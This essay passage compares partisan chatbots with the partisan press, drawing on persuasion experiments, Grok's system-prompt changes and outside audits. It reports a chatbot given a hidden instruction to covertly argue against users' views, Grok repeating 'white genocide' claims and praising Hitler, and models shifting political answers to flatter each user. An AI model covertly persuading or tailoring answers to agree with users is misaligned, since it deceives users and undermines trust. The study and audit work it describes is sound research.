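| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |

The coaching let the debaters study their own conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write short replies at human speed.

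This suggests that a chatbot's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can supply during a conversation. A newspaper can also print a long article full of facts, so the fact that a chatbot is more persuasive than a human who types slowly doesn't prove that it would be more persuasive than a newspaper. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that holding a conversation or tailoring messages to the individual changed them little more than a single generic message did.

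### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

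- In the covert group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. It could do so only in passing, when a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end its members had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

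Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they thought opinions on it would be easy to change. Few politicians talk about it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
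| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A single open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The researchers calculated the percentage-point figures afterwards by treating support for the payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The confidence interval for the covert effect includes zero, so the covert argument may not have changed that vote. On the full attitude scale, the covert effect was just large enough to be statistically significant.

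The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in everybody's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Still, 40% of the covert group never came across the argument, and the chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

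Rarity explains only part of the result. Among people who did meet the argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats had suggested plenty of openings for the argument later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but they changed their minds no more. Passing mentions persuade weakly, and the sentences about basic income typically totaled only 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

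A side experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that a slanted chatbot can shift attitudes once people are discussing the subject with it. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. This is perhaps the closest of their tests to an openly partisan chatbot answering a political question, although nobody told the participants about the slant.

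Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the owner. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it significantly less during the study. A chatbot that argued more forcefully would probably change more minds but also put off more users. An openly partisan chatbot avoids part of this trade-off because its owner is not hiding the bias.

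The study may overstate or understate how much a partisan chatbot would move opinion. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to influence them than it would normally have, and opinions on abortion or immigration would be harder to move. But the instruction was deliberately mild and covered a single issue. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. The study also lasted only eight weeks, while Fox News took years to gain influence, although weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

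### Why the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare

The chatbot results can be put into the formula for the persuasion rate, but there are several reasons not to trust the ranking this produces. Everybody in the third group had the open conversation, so its persuasion rate would be at least 21%, slightly above the usual range for partisan media. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points, so the rate for covert persuasion would be at least 1/0.51, or about 2%. On these figures, a chatbot that argues openly is at least as persuasive as a partisan newspaper, and one that argues covertly is much less persuasive.

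The media studies count votes, while most chatbot experiments record opinions. DellaVigna and Gentzkow left out research that relied mainly on self-reported attitudes. Someone can say in a survey that they now like the idea of $1,500 a month and still vote for a candidate who opposes it. Points on a scale are also different from percentages of people. If average support for a candidate rises by four points out of 100, everyone may like the candidate slightly more without anyone changing their vote.

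Chatbots can affect what people do as well as what they say. In the last of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. But it is easier to persuade people to donate to a well-liked charity than to vote for the other party.

People also choose their newspapers and channels, whereas in experiments the researchers decide who talks to a chatbot and what it argues. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against each person's view. An openly partisan chatbot would mostly attract users who already agree with it, and their views can't move as far in its direction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to either weaken or strengthen people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. It made people less confident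 in their views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident.

If that result holds generally, a conservative chatbot would do little to harden the opinions of its conservative users. It could still affect an election by getting more of them to vote. DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute part of the Fox News effect to higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic districts.

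Participants in the open conversation answered the final questions immediately afterwards, whereas an election result reflects whatever remains of an effect after days or months, as well as what the other side has said in the meantime. Ladd and Lenz point out that rival campaigns tend to cancel each other out, which can hide the influence of each one. These experiments show what a chatbot can do when no opponent replies.

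Velez and colleagues avoid many of these problems by comparing open and covert persuasion using the same people, issue and questions. Their comparison reliably shows that open persuasion works better once a conversation takes place, but it cannot show whether either works better than a newspaper.

### How many voters would a chatbot reach?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning. It treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, because a message has to reach people before it can persuade them.

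About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, and 24% used one daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Fewer use them for news or politics. The Next Web (2026) reported Pew's finding that 13% of Americans used chatbots for news. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that, in a May survey of registered voters, 15% planned to get political information from a chatbot, while 68% were likely to learn about candidates from news articles.

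Politics is a small part of what users ask about. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

A rough calculation shows how reach and effect combine. Let r be the share of voters that a chatbot reaches, m the share of those who do not already take its side, and s the shift among them in percentage points. The shift in the whole electorate is then

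r × m × s.

The second term is needed because the 21-point shift came from arguing against each person's own view, but an owner who argues for one side can win over only people on the other side.

| Scenario | r | m | s | Shift in the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT argues covertly for one side | 0.44 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 points |
| Everyone who plans to ask a chatbot about politics has one openly persuasive conversation, always for the same side | 0.15 | 0.5 | 21 | 1.6 points |
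| An openly partisan chatbot persuades all its users who disagree with it as well as in the experiment | 0.03 | 0.2 | 21 | 0.1 points |

The first row uses the share of American adults who ever use ChatGPT. The last row uses the share who use Character.ai, 3%, which is probably higher than the share who use any existing openly partisan chatbot. The value of m in that row is a guess based on He and colleagues' experiment, in which people picked a left-leaning or a right-leaning fact-checker. If the experiment had included equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, about 15% of the right-leaning fact-checker's users would have been liberals, and about 29% of the left-leaning one's would have been conservatives.

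Most of these assumptions favor a larger effect for the chatbot. The covert figure comes from people who were paid to use an assistant often, on an issue where opinions move easily, and the true effect could be zero. The other two rows assume that the effect of a conversation lasts until election day and changes how people vote. The second also assumes that every company pushes opinion in the same direction. However, the table leaves out repeated persuasion over several years.

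Even the smaller estimated effects could matter in a close race. Covert persuasion by ChatGPT has an estimated effect of 0.2 points, about as large as the nationwide effect that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for Fox News in 2000.

### What can the scale objection claim?

People who object that chatbots are more powerful than a partisan press could mean that each conversation has a larger effect, that chatbots reach more people, or that one owner controls a great many conversations.

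There is strong evidence that a chatbot that sets out to persuade can move opinion further in a single conversation of a few minutes than a skilled debater can. But nobody has shown that it changes more votes than reading a newspaper every morning does, and Argyle's results cast doubt on whether conversation adds much. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than an ordinary one, yet it still changed their minds. Declaring a purpose evidently doesn't make a chatbot harmless, though experiments that vary what users are told test this better.

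The objection is weaker on reach at present, because many more people read the news than ask a chatbot about politics, and openly partisan chatbots have very few users. That could change quickly if people start asking chatbots about elections as routinely as they now use search engines.

The argument from control is the most serious. When Murdoch's Sun changed sides, every reader got the new message the next morning, but other papers kept their own positions. Martin and Yurukoglu used their model to estimate how much more power the owner of a news channel would have without rivals. They measured that power by how far the owner could swing the presidential vote by moving from the slant that most helped one party to the one that most helped the other.

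| Owner controls | Possible swing in 2000 | Possible swing in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Fox News | 1.3 points | 15.7 points |
| CNN | 3.2 points | 18.6 points |
| All three | 4.7 points | 28.9 points |

This is a worst case, in which owners care only about votes and accept losing viewers. The slant that would have attracted the largest audience was close to the centre for all three channels, so commercial pressure would normally limit how far an owner could shift the coverage. Ownership still matters, especially for CNN, which had the greatest potential influence of the three because it had many viewers, a favourable place in the channel list and broad appeal. Fox News could have gained little influence by moving further to the right, because it would have lost the liberal viewers it still had a chance of persuading.

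General assistants are in CNN's position. People of every political persuasion use ChatGPT and Gemini, and one change to a system prompt can alter everyone's answers. The owner of a small chatbot that declares its politics has little of this power, because most people who would need persuading never open it. The scale objection therefore applies mainly to large assistants whose owners call them neutral. It would also apply to an openly partisan chatbot that became as popular as ChatGPT, and that chatbot could argue openly, which was the method that worked best in the experiments.

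## Can anyone outside the company see how a chatbot is steered?

Outsiders can often tell that a chatbot's answers have changed, but seldom what its owner did to change them. The public record is fullest for Grok, partly because its owner has published many of its system prompts and it answers many questions publicly on X.

### What outsiders can see

An owner can steer a chatbot through its training text, fine-tuning, internal features, system prompt or retrieval. The times in this table are rough.

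| Point of steering | What outsiders can see | How fast the owner can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Usually only a general description | Months, with a new model |
| Fine-tuning | Sometimes the written guidelines, but not the examples or ratings | Days or weeks |
| Internal features | Nothing, unless the owner releases the model | Minutes |
| System prompt | The text, if the owner publishes it or a user coaxes it out of the chatbot | Minutes |
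| Retrieval | The sources cited, and sometimes the searches | Minutes |

Users and rivals can measure a lean in the answers, but they can't trace it to particular training texts. Fine-tuning is almost as hard to inspect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, people rank them, and further training makes the model favour the kind they ranked highest. Someone must first decide which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their general rules on this, but outsiders can't see the tens of thousands of judgments that raters make under them.

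An owner can also adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) cites research by Kim, Evans and Schein which found that models represent political perspectives as simple patterns in that activity. Strengthening such a pattern could move the answers towards one side without changing the system prompt, so someone who read the prompt would find no sign of this.

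Retrieval is the easiest step for users to observe, because many chatbots list their sources. That is how Axios could tell that Truth Search relied on conservative outlets. But one-sided sources don't prove that the owner steered the search, because outsiders can influence which sources a chatbot uses. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, discusses the Ballot Brief, a website that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the midterm elections. In Washington Post tests that Werdmuller quotes, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on nonprofit voter guides at first but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

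Owners can add filters that block a question before the model receives it or alter an answer afterwards. Timoneda concludes that an outsider usually can't tell which of all these steps produced a chatbot's behaviour. In October 2026, for example, Google's AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, would not tell Americans who had won the 2020 presidential election. Molloy (2026) reports in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that it answered people who connected through France or Taiwan, and that Google's Gemini app answered that Joe Biden had won. The public quickly noticed the refusal, but nobody outside Google could check the company's explanation that it was a technical gap.

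### Grok in 2025

In May 2025 an employee of xAI added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt without permission. Grok repeated the claim in public replies on X, some to people who had asked about something else, until xAI removed the passage. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts, but Kröger and Barkett note that the altered prompt never became public. Also in May, according to PolitiFact, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that Nazi Germany had murdered about six million Jews.

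Grok's politics changed several times that summer. In June it said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The Decoder reports that by July 6 Grok's system prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction, to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

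Within days Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. Musk gave a different explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The instruction and the compliance could both have contributed, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each had.

Musk released a new version, Grok 4, on July 9. It often looked up his opinions before answering. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this by asking it whether people should colonise Mars. Users could catch the behaviour because Grok 4 displayed its reasoning step by step, but they couldn't see whether anybody had told it to consult Musk's views. Someone told only that Grok was conservative, or that it was neutral, would not have expected it to consult its owner.

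### The New York Times comparison

The New York Times measured how much the changes to the system prompt had affected Grok's answers. It took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API, which lets developers' programs send questions to the model. The reporters added the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates to recreate Grok's earlier behaviour.

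By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times article quoted by FlowingData (2025). These shares don't measure how far the answers moved.

When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say "without neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, it said that data associated the left with more violent incidents. On July 8, Grok said that there might be infinitely many genders. On July 11, xAI told it to "not blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media, and Grok then called that idea "subjective fluff".

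The heise online article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that only one update, made just after the antisemitic posts, went against Grok's rightward trend. On July 15, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

Musk disliked Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix the answer "by morning". WBUR (2025) reports that Grok's answer to the same question then changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

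The Times comparison is strong evidence that steering through the prompt works, because the reporters could change the prompt and see how the answers changed. They also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. But some answers moved left, so an owner who wants a conservative chatbot can't be sure of getting one by rewriting the prompt. The comparison also depended on xAI having published its old prompts. If an owner keeps its prompts secret, reporters can still repeat their questions, but they can't recreate earlier versions of the chatbot.

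### What has happened to Grok since?

In November 2025, Grok was still recommending Democrats to some users. PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, described a screenshot in which Grok advised voting for every Democrat on a sample ballot from Virginia. Grok also recommended a Democratic ballot measure in California to the site's own writer. These are anecdotes, and conservative sites have a reason to publicise them. Musk and xAI have since promoted a Grok update as the only "non-woke" platform, Miller reported for Fox News.

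Timoneda has better evidence of a change. He tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. His scripted users differed only in their politics, which they revealed in small talk before asking about abortion and pressing twice for a direct answer. An AI model scored Grok's positions from 0, the most opposed to abortion, to 10.

Grok 3 tended to agree with whoever was asking. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal users, depending on the stage of the conversation. It still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones.

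An ordinary measure of bias would have missed most of this change. If every refusal counts as a neutral 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72. The change matches Musk's public statements, but it could be a side effect of other training, and Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat his first test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

### The Convovo study

In October 2026 a study found that Grok and one of OpenAI's models supported opposite parties when researchers made them choose. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the coming midterm elections. The researchers sent the question through the APIs, with web search switched on, and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

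Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) made the models sound more decisive than they were. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) checked Convovo's published data, which covers 479 races with three answers from each model. The 92% for Grok and 97% for GPT leave out refusals and votes for other candidates.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
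|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Another candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report on the study, says the two models agreed in less than 10% of races. Grok picked the Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 75% of its answers. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

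The models also searched differently. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and X in 41%, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, so GPT's sources may reflect business interests as well as politics. GPT tended to look up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and usually searched for both candidates. It was more likely to choose the Democrat if the Republican was caught up in a scandal.

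At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test in 30 races, this time without web search and with the candidates' names given to the models. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused to choose in the other five races. Grok chose three Democrats and refused in the other 27. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

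Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to support a choice they already favoured. That is plausible for GPT, whose preference survived without any sources, but less certain for Grok. Convovo later ran all 479 races without search and with names and parties supplied. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT. A refusal shows no preference, so the test can't show whether Grok had one before it started searching. The later test also changed the question by adding the names, as well as removing access to the web.

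Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, which Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". They might tell Grok how to search, or they might have nothing to do with politics. SpaceXAI, as Grok's owner is now called, did not respond to TechCrunch in time. Although Convovo had Grok's answers, searches and sources, it couldn't tell whether anyone had steered Grok towards Republicans.

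OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo had also found that both consumer apps refused the question. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) supports the broader point that tests run through a developer interface do not reliably show how the consumer app behaves. It cites work showing that the same prompt can get different responses from a bare model and from a real user's account.

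The objection is sound if the study is read as describing what ChatGPT tells voters, but the model still showed a preference when it had to choose. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) calls the objection true but incomplete, because Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received similar recommendations. Developers also build their own products on the API, and their users may never learn which model is answering.

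### One public edition, millions of private conversations

In 1872, a Democratic editor could buy the Albany Evening Journal, read exactly what its Republican subscribers were reading and print a reply. OpenAI's rivals can ask ChatGPT as many questions as they like, but they can't see the answers other users get.

Timoneda tested six systems in 7,500 conversations and found that several treated users differently according to their politics. On abortion, OpenAI's model moved towards each user's views. Anthropic's Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with everyone else 5% of the time or less, though it did not adopt the conservatives' views. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Somebody who asked each system the same question once would not see these differences in treatment.

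The systems were more consistent on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism even to users who sympathised with it, and four gave nearly the same answers on climate change to sceptics as to anyone else. Grok was the main exception, averaging 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus on climate when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics.

ChatGPT also adapts to people in ordinary use, though only slightly. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the midterms. A browser extension put election questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers from −3 (favouring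 Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without knowing which had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The slant came mainly from emphasis, since sources and tone hardly differed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One of the two went to a Democratic user in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The raters scored that answer −3 and a version without memory 0.

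These preliminary results suggest that personalisation isn't making ChatGPT promote a different party to each user. But a rival or journalist who tested it from a fresh account would have missed both the small average shift and the answer in Michigan. Tailoring can also arise without anyone intending it, because people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, and training on those ratings can teach a model to agree with its users, including on politics.

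Some chatbot conversations are public. *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 questions to Grok on X and its replies, which anyone could read and dispute. People probably noticed the "white genocide" and Hitler episodes so quickly because Grok's replies were public. In a private app, each user might have seen one strange answer and taken it for a glitch. Gab's Arya, which is openly partisan, has also replied in public on X, where its opponents can answer it. But a chatbot's owner has to choose to put it there, and outsiders can't tell from its replies on X what it tells people in private.

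### How much do published prompts reveal?

Publishing the system prompt is the simplest remedy for secrecy. Publishing xAI's prompts let the Times compare versions of Grok and let anyone read that xAI had told Grok to be politically incorrect. Anthropic also publishes prompts, though Kröger and Barkett say companies often keep them secret.

A published prompt shows only one of the ways a chatbot can be steered. It would not show a change in fine-tuning, internal features or the ranking of search results. Outsiders also have to trust that the prompt is complete and in use. The change in May 2025 was an unannounced edit, and the extra tokens in Convovo's requests show that a model can receive input that its user can't inspect. Publishing prompts therefore reveals the most about owners who are already fairly candid.

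### Can repeated tests catch a change?

Kröger and Barkett show that outsiders can detect a changed prompt without seeing it. They ask a chatbot a set of questions several times on two occasions and use a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They average the numbers for each occasion and calculate how similar the two averages are, a figure called s. Then they shuffle the answers to each question between the two occasions N times and count how often the similarity is as low as s or lower. If that happens c times,

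p = c/N.

For example, if 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity that low, p is 0.003, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A p below 0.05 counts as a change.

In trials with three models, the test was right 95–98% of the time when some prompts told the model to hold a religious view, and 98–100% of the time when some prompts told it to believe a political conspiracy theory but not to mention it. Kröger and Barkett also rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour conservative Christianity. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, but these used only one altered prompt.

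The test can't show what changed or in which direction, and even spelling mistakes in a prompt can trigger it. At that threshold, it would raise two or three false alarms a year if run weekly on a chatbot that never changed. Kröger and Barkett haven't tried it on fine-tuning, training text or retrieval. It needs a sample from before the change, so it can't detect steering present since a chatbot's launch.

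Its original purpose was to check whether a service uses a particular prompt. An auditor could therefore use it to check whether a service really uses the prompt it publishes, as long as the same model is available without the owner's hidden instructions.

Other groups already run outside tests. The website AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), tracks over time which topics models flag or refuse. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT's web answers through an API, so the researchers had to imitate them with several other OpenAI tools. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) put questions about voting and disputed election claims to six companies' consumer models and recorded which sources the models cited.

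A single test of sources can mislead, though. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used on the Senate races and noted Grok's frequent use of the New York Times. Convovo had found Grok citing Turning Point Action. Both findings could be right, because a model may search differently when it is asked to pick a candidate.

Audit results can also go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies update many models silently, so a model with the same name may behave differently from one month to the next. The auditor's questions can also influence the result. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts. When the researchers made the person asking explicitly conservative, the lean shrank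 sharply and in several cases reversed. Making that person progressive changed almost nothing, which suggests that the models had already assumed a progressive was asking.

OpenAI says, in a statement in Miller's article, that fewer than 0.01% of responses in its real traffic show detectable political bias. Outsiders can't check that figure because only OpenAI has the conversations. The Princeton method comes closest to such a check because it uses real accounts with the users' consent, but reaching 160 people took considerable effort. Repeated tests are good at catching large changes that affect everyone, but much worse at catching a slight slant that only some users receive.

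### Newspapers keep secrets too

Defenders of partisan chatbots can fairly reply that newspapers don't open their editorial meetings to the public. The Republican papers that ignored Teapot Dome did not explain why, and readers of the Sun had no say in Rupert Murdoch's switch to Labour. If newspaper owners in a free press don't have to reveal how they make decisions, it seems unfair to demand that of a chatbot's owner.

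The comparison with the press is right about motives and methods. Democracies judge a newspaper mainly by what it prints and could judge a chatbot by its answers. But people could discover the Republican papers' silence because other papers had printed the story and copies of both sets of papers survived. Most chatbot answers leave no public copy, and outsiders can no longer question a model once the company retires it.

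In one respect, chatbots are easier to investigate than newspapers. Nobody could have asked the Sun to cover the 1997 election again under different instructions, but reporters did almost that with Grok. An auditor can ask a chatbot about a story it has never mentioned, or pose as a conservative and then as a liberal. Secrecy about methods is therefore a weaker objection to chatbots, as long as owners keep old versions available and let outsiders test the product people use.

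An openly partisan chatbot is even easier to audit, because an outsider doesn't have to establish what its owner did, as they would to show that a supposedly neutral chatbot is steered. They can simply compare its answers with its declared viewpoint, as the Washington Post's test allowed people to do with Arya. This comparison can expose a false label, but it can't show what the chatbot tells a particular user in private, or whether it favours its owner on subjects the label doesn't mention.

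## Do people treat a chatbot as a partisan speaker or as a neutral adviser?

Readers of a nineteenth-century party paper expected it to take a side and could allow for that. Many people expect accurate information from a chatbot, and in some surveys they trust it more than the news media. Researchers know much less about whether people think chatbots are politically neutral.

### How much do people trust chatbots on politics?

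Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Each person rated six sources of information on two of six subjects, so about 670 people answered the questions about elections. The table shows how many trusted the accuracy of what chatbots told them.

| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust chatbots very much |
|---|---|---|
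| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every subject, more people trusted chatbots than trusted social media or newspapers and television. On elections, fewer people trusted chatbots than trusted online search, experts, or friends and family.

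The comparison with the press is hard to interpret because the questionnaire grouped Britain's partisan newspapers together with its impartial broadcasters. It therefore can't show whether people trust a chatbot more than a television bulletin, or only more than the Telegraph and the Mirror. The survey also asked about accuracy, and people can trust a source's facts while knowing its politics. A Labour voter may well believe the Telegraph's report of an election result.

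Trust in chatbots is probably lower among the whole British public than in Enock and Margetts's sample. They recruited participants through a website for online studies, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Weekly users were also more likely to trust chatbots, with odds three to five times as high as everyone else's.

American voters seem more doubtful. In June 2026, pollsters asked 2,585 people how much they trusted AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. According to The Center Square's *Poll*, 29% of voters answered "not very much" and 28% "not at all". But the question combined accuracy with bias, so someone who thinks chatbots are fair but make mistakes could give the same answer as someone who thinks they are propaganda.

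Chatbot users interviewed at greater length were more positive about chatbots. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research group, found in October 2025 that interviewees generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media, though few knew much about how either works. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that quotes these interviews, suspects that users don't recognise the slant in what they read. That may be true, but trust alone doesn't prove it, because people can notice a slant and still find a source useful.

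### Do people think chatbots are neutral?

No recent survey appears to have asked people directly whether chatbots are politically neutral. The closest is a June 2025 survey in which the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether generative AI is a "neutral" tool. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports that 39% said no, 35% said yes and 26% were unsure. The margin of error is 3.8 points, so the first two groups may be the same size.

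People who answered yes agreed that everything depends on how someone uses the tool, which they might say of any tool. Those who answered no agreed that AI carries assumptions however anyone uses it, but they may have been thinking of assumptions about race, religion or business rather than party politics.

A large survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed that Americans of both parties can see a slant in particular chatbot answers. But the researchers had asked people to look for a slant, and someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage while cooking dinner probably isn't looking for one.

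An experiment offers indirect evidence. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each and asked them to rate each headline's accuracy from 0 to 10. They divided the participants into four groups:

- One group saw no assessment of the headlines.
- Another saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies the political bias of news coverage.
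- A third saw the same labels reversed.
- The last saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether each headline was credible.

On average, GroundNews labels raised the ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. The labels worked well when a headline matched the reader's side, but readers discounted them when it didn't, and conservatives found them less persuasive than liberals and moderates did. ChatGPT's assessments raised the ratings fairly evenly, whichever side a headline suited and whatever the reader's politics. Hoq and his co-authors infer that people perceived ChatGPT as more neutral.

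The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought so, and another explanation is possible. A GroundNews label draws attention to the politics of the coverage, which invites a partisan reaction, while ChatGPT assessed whether the headline was true. A human fact-checker's verdict might have influenced both sides just as evenly. Party differences also remained. Liberals reacted most strongly when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate, and the effect of its verdicts still depended partly on whether the headline suited the reader's side.

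### Why machines seem objective

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine has no opinions. People know that a human editor has political views, but they assume that a computer that picks or writes a story does not.

*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher of science Donna Haraway, who argued that all knowledge comes from people in particular circumstances. She called the illusion of "seeing everything from nowhere" the "god trick". Later writers applied this to data, which can look neutral because readers don't see who collected it. A chatbot's answer can easily look neutral too, because it blends the work of thousands of unnamed writers into one even tone, whereas a newspaper editorial appears under the paper's name.

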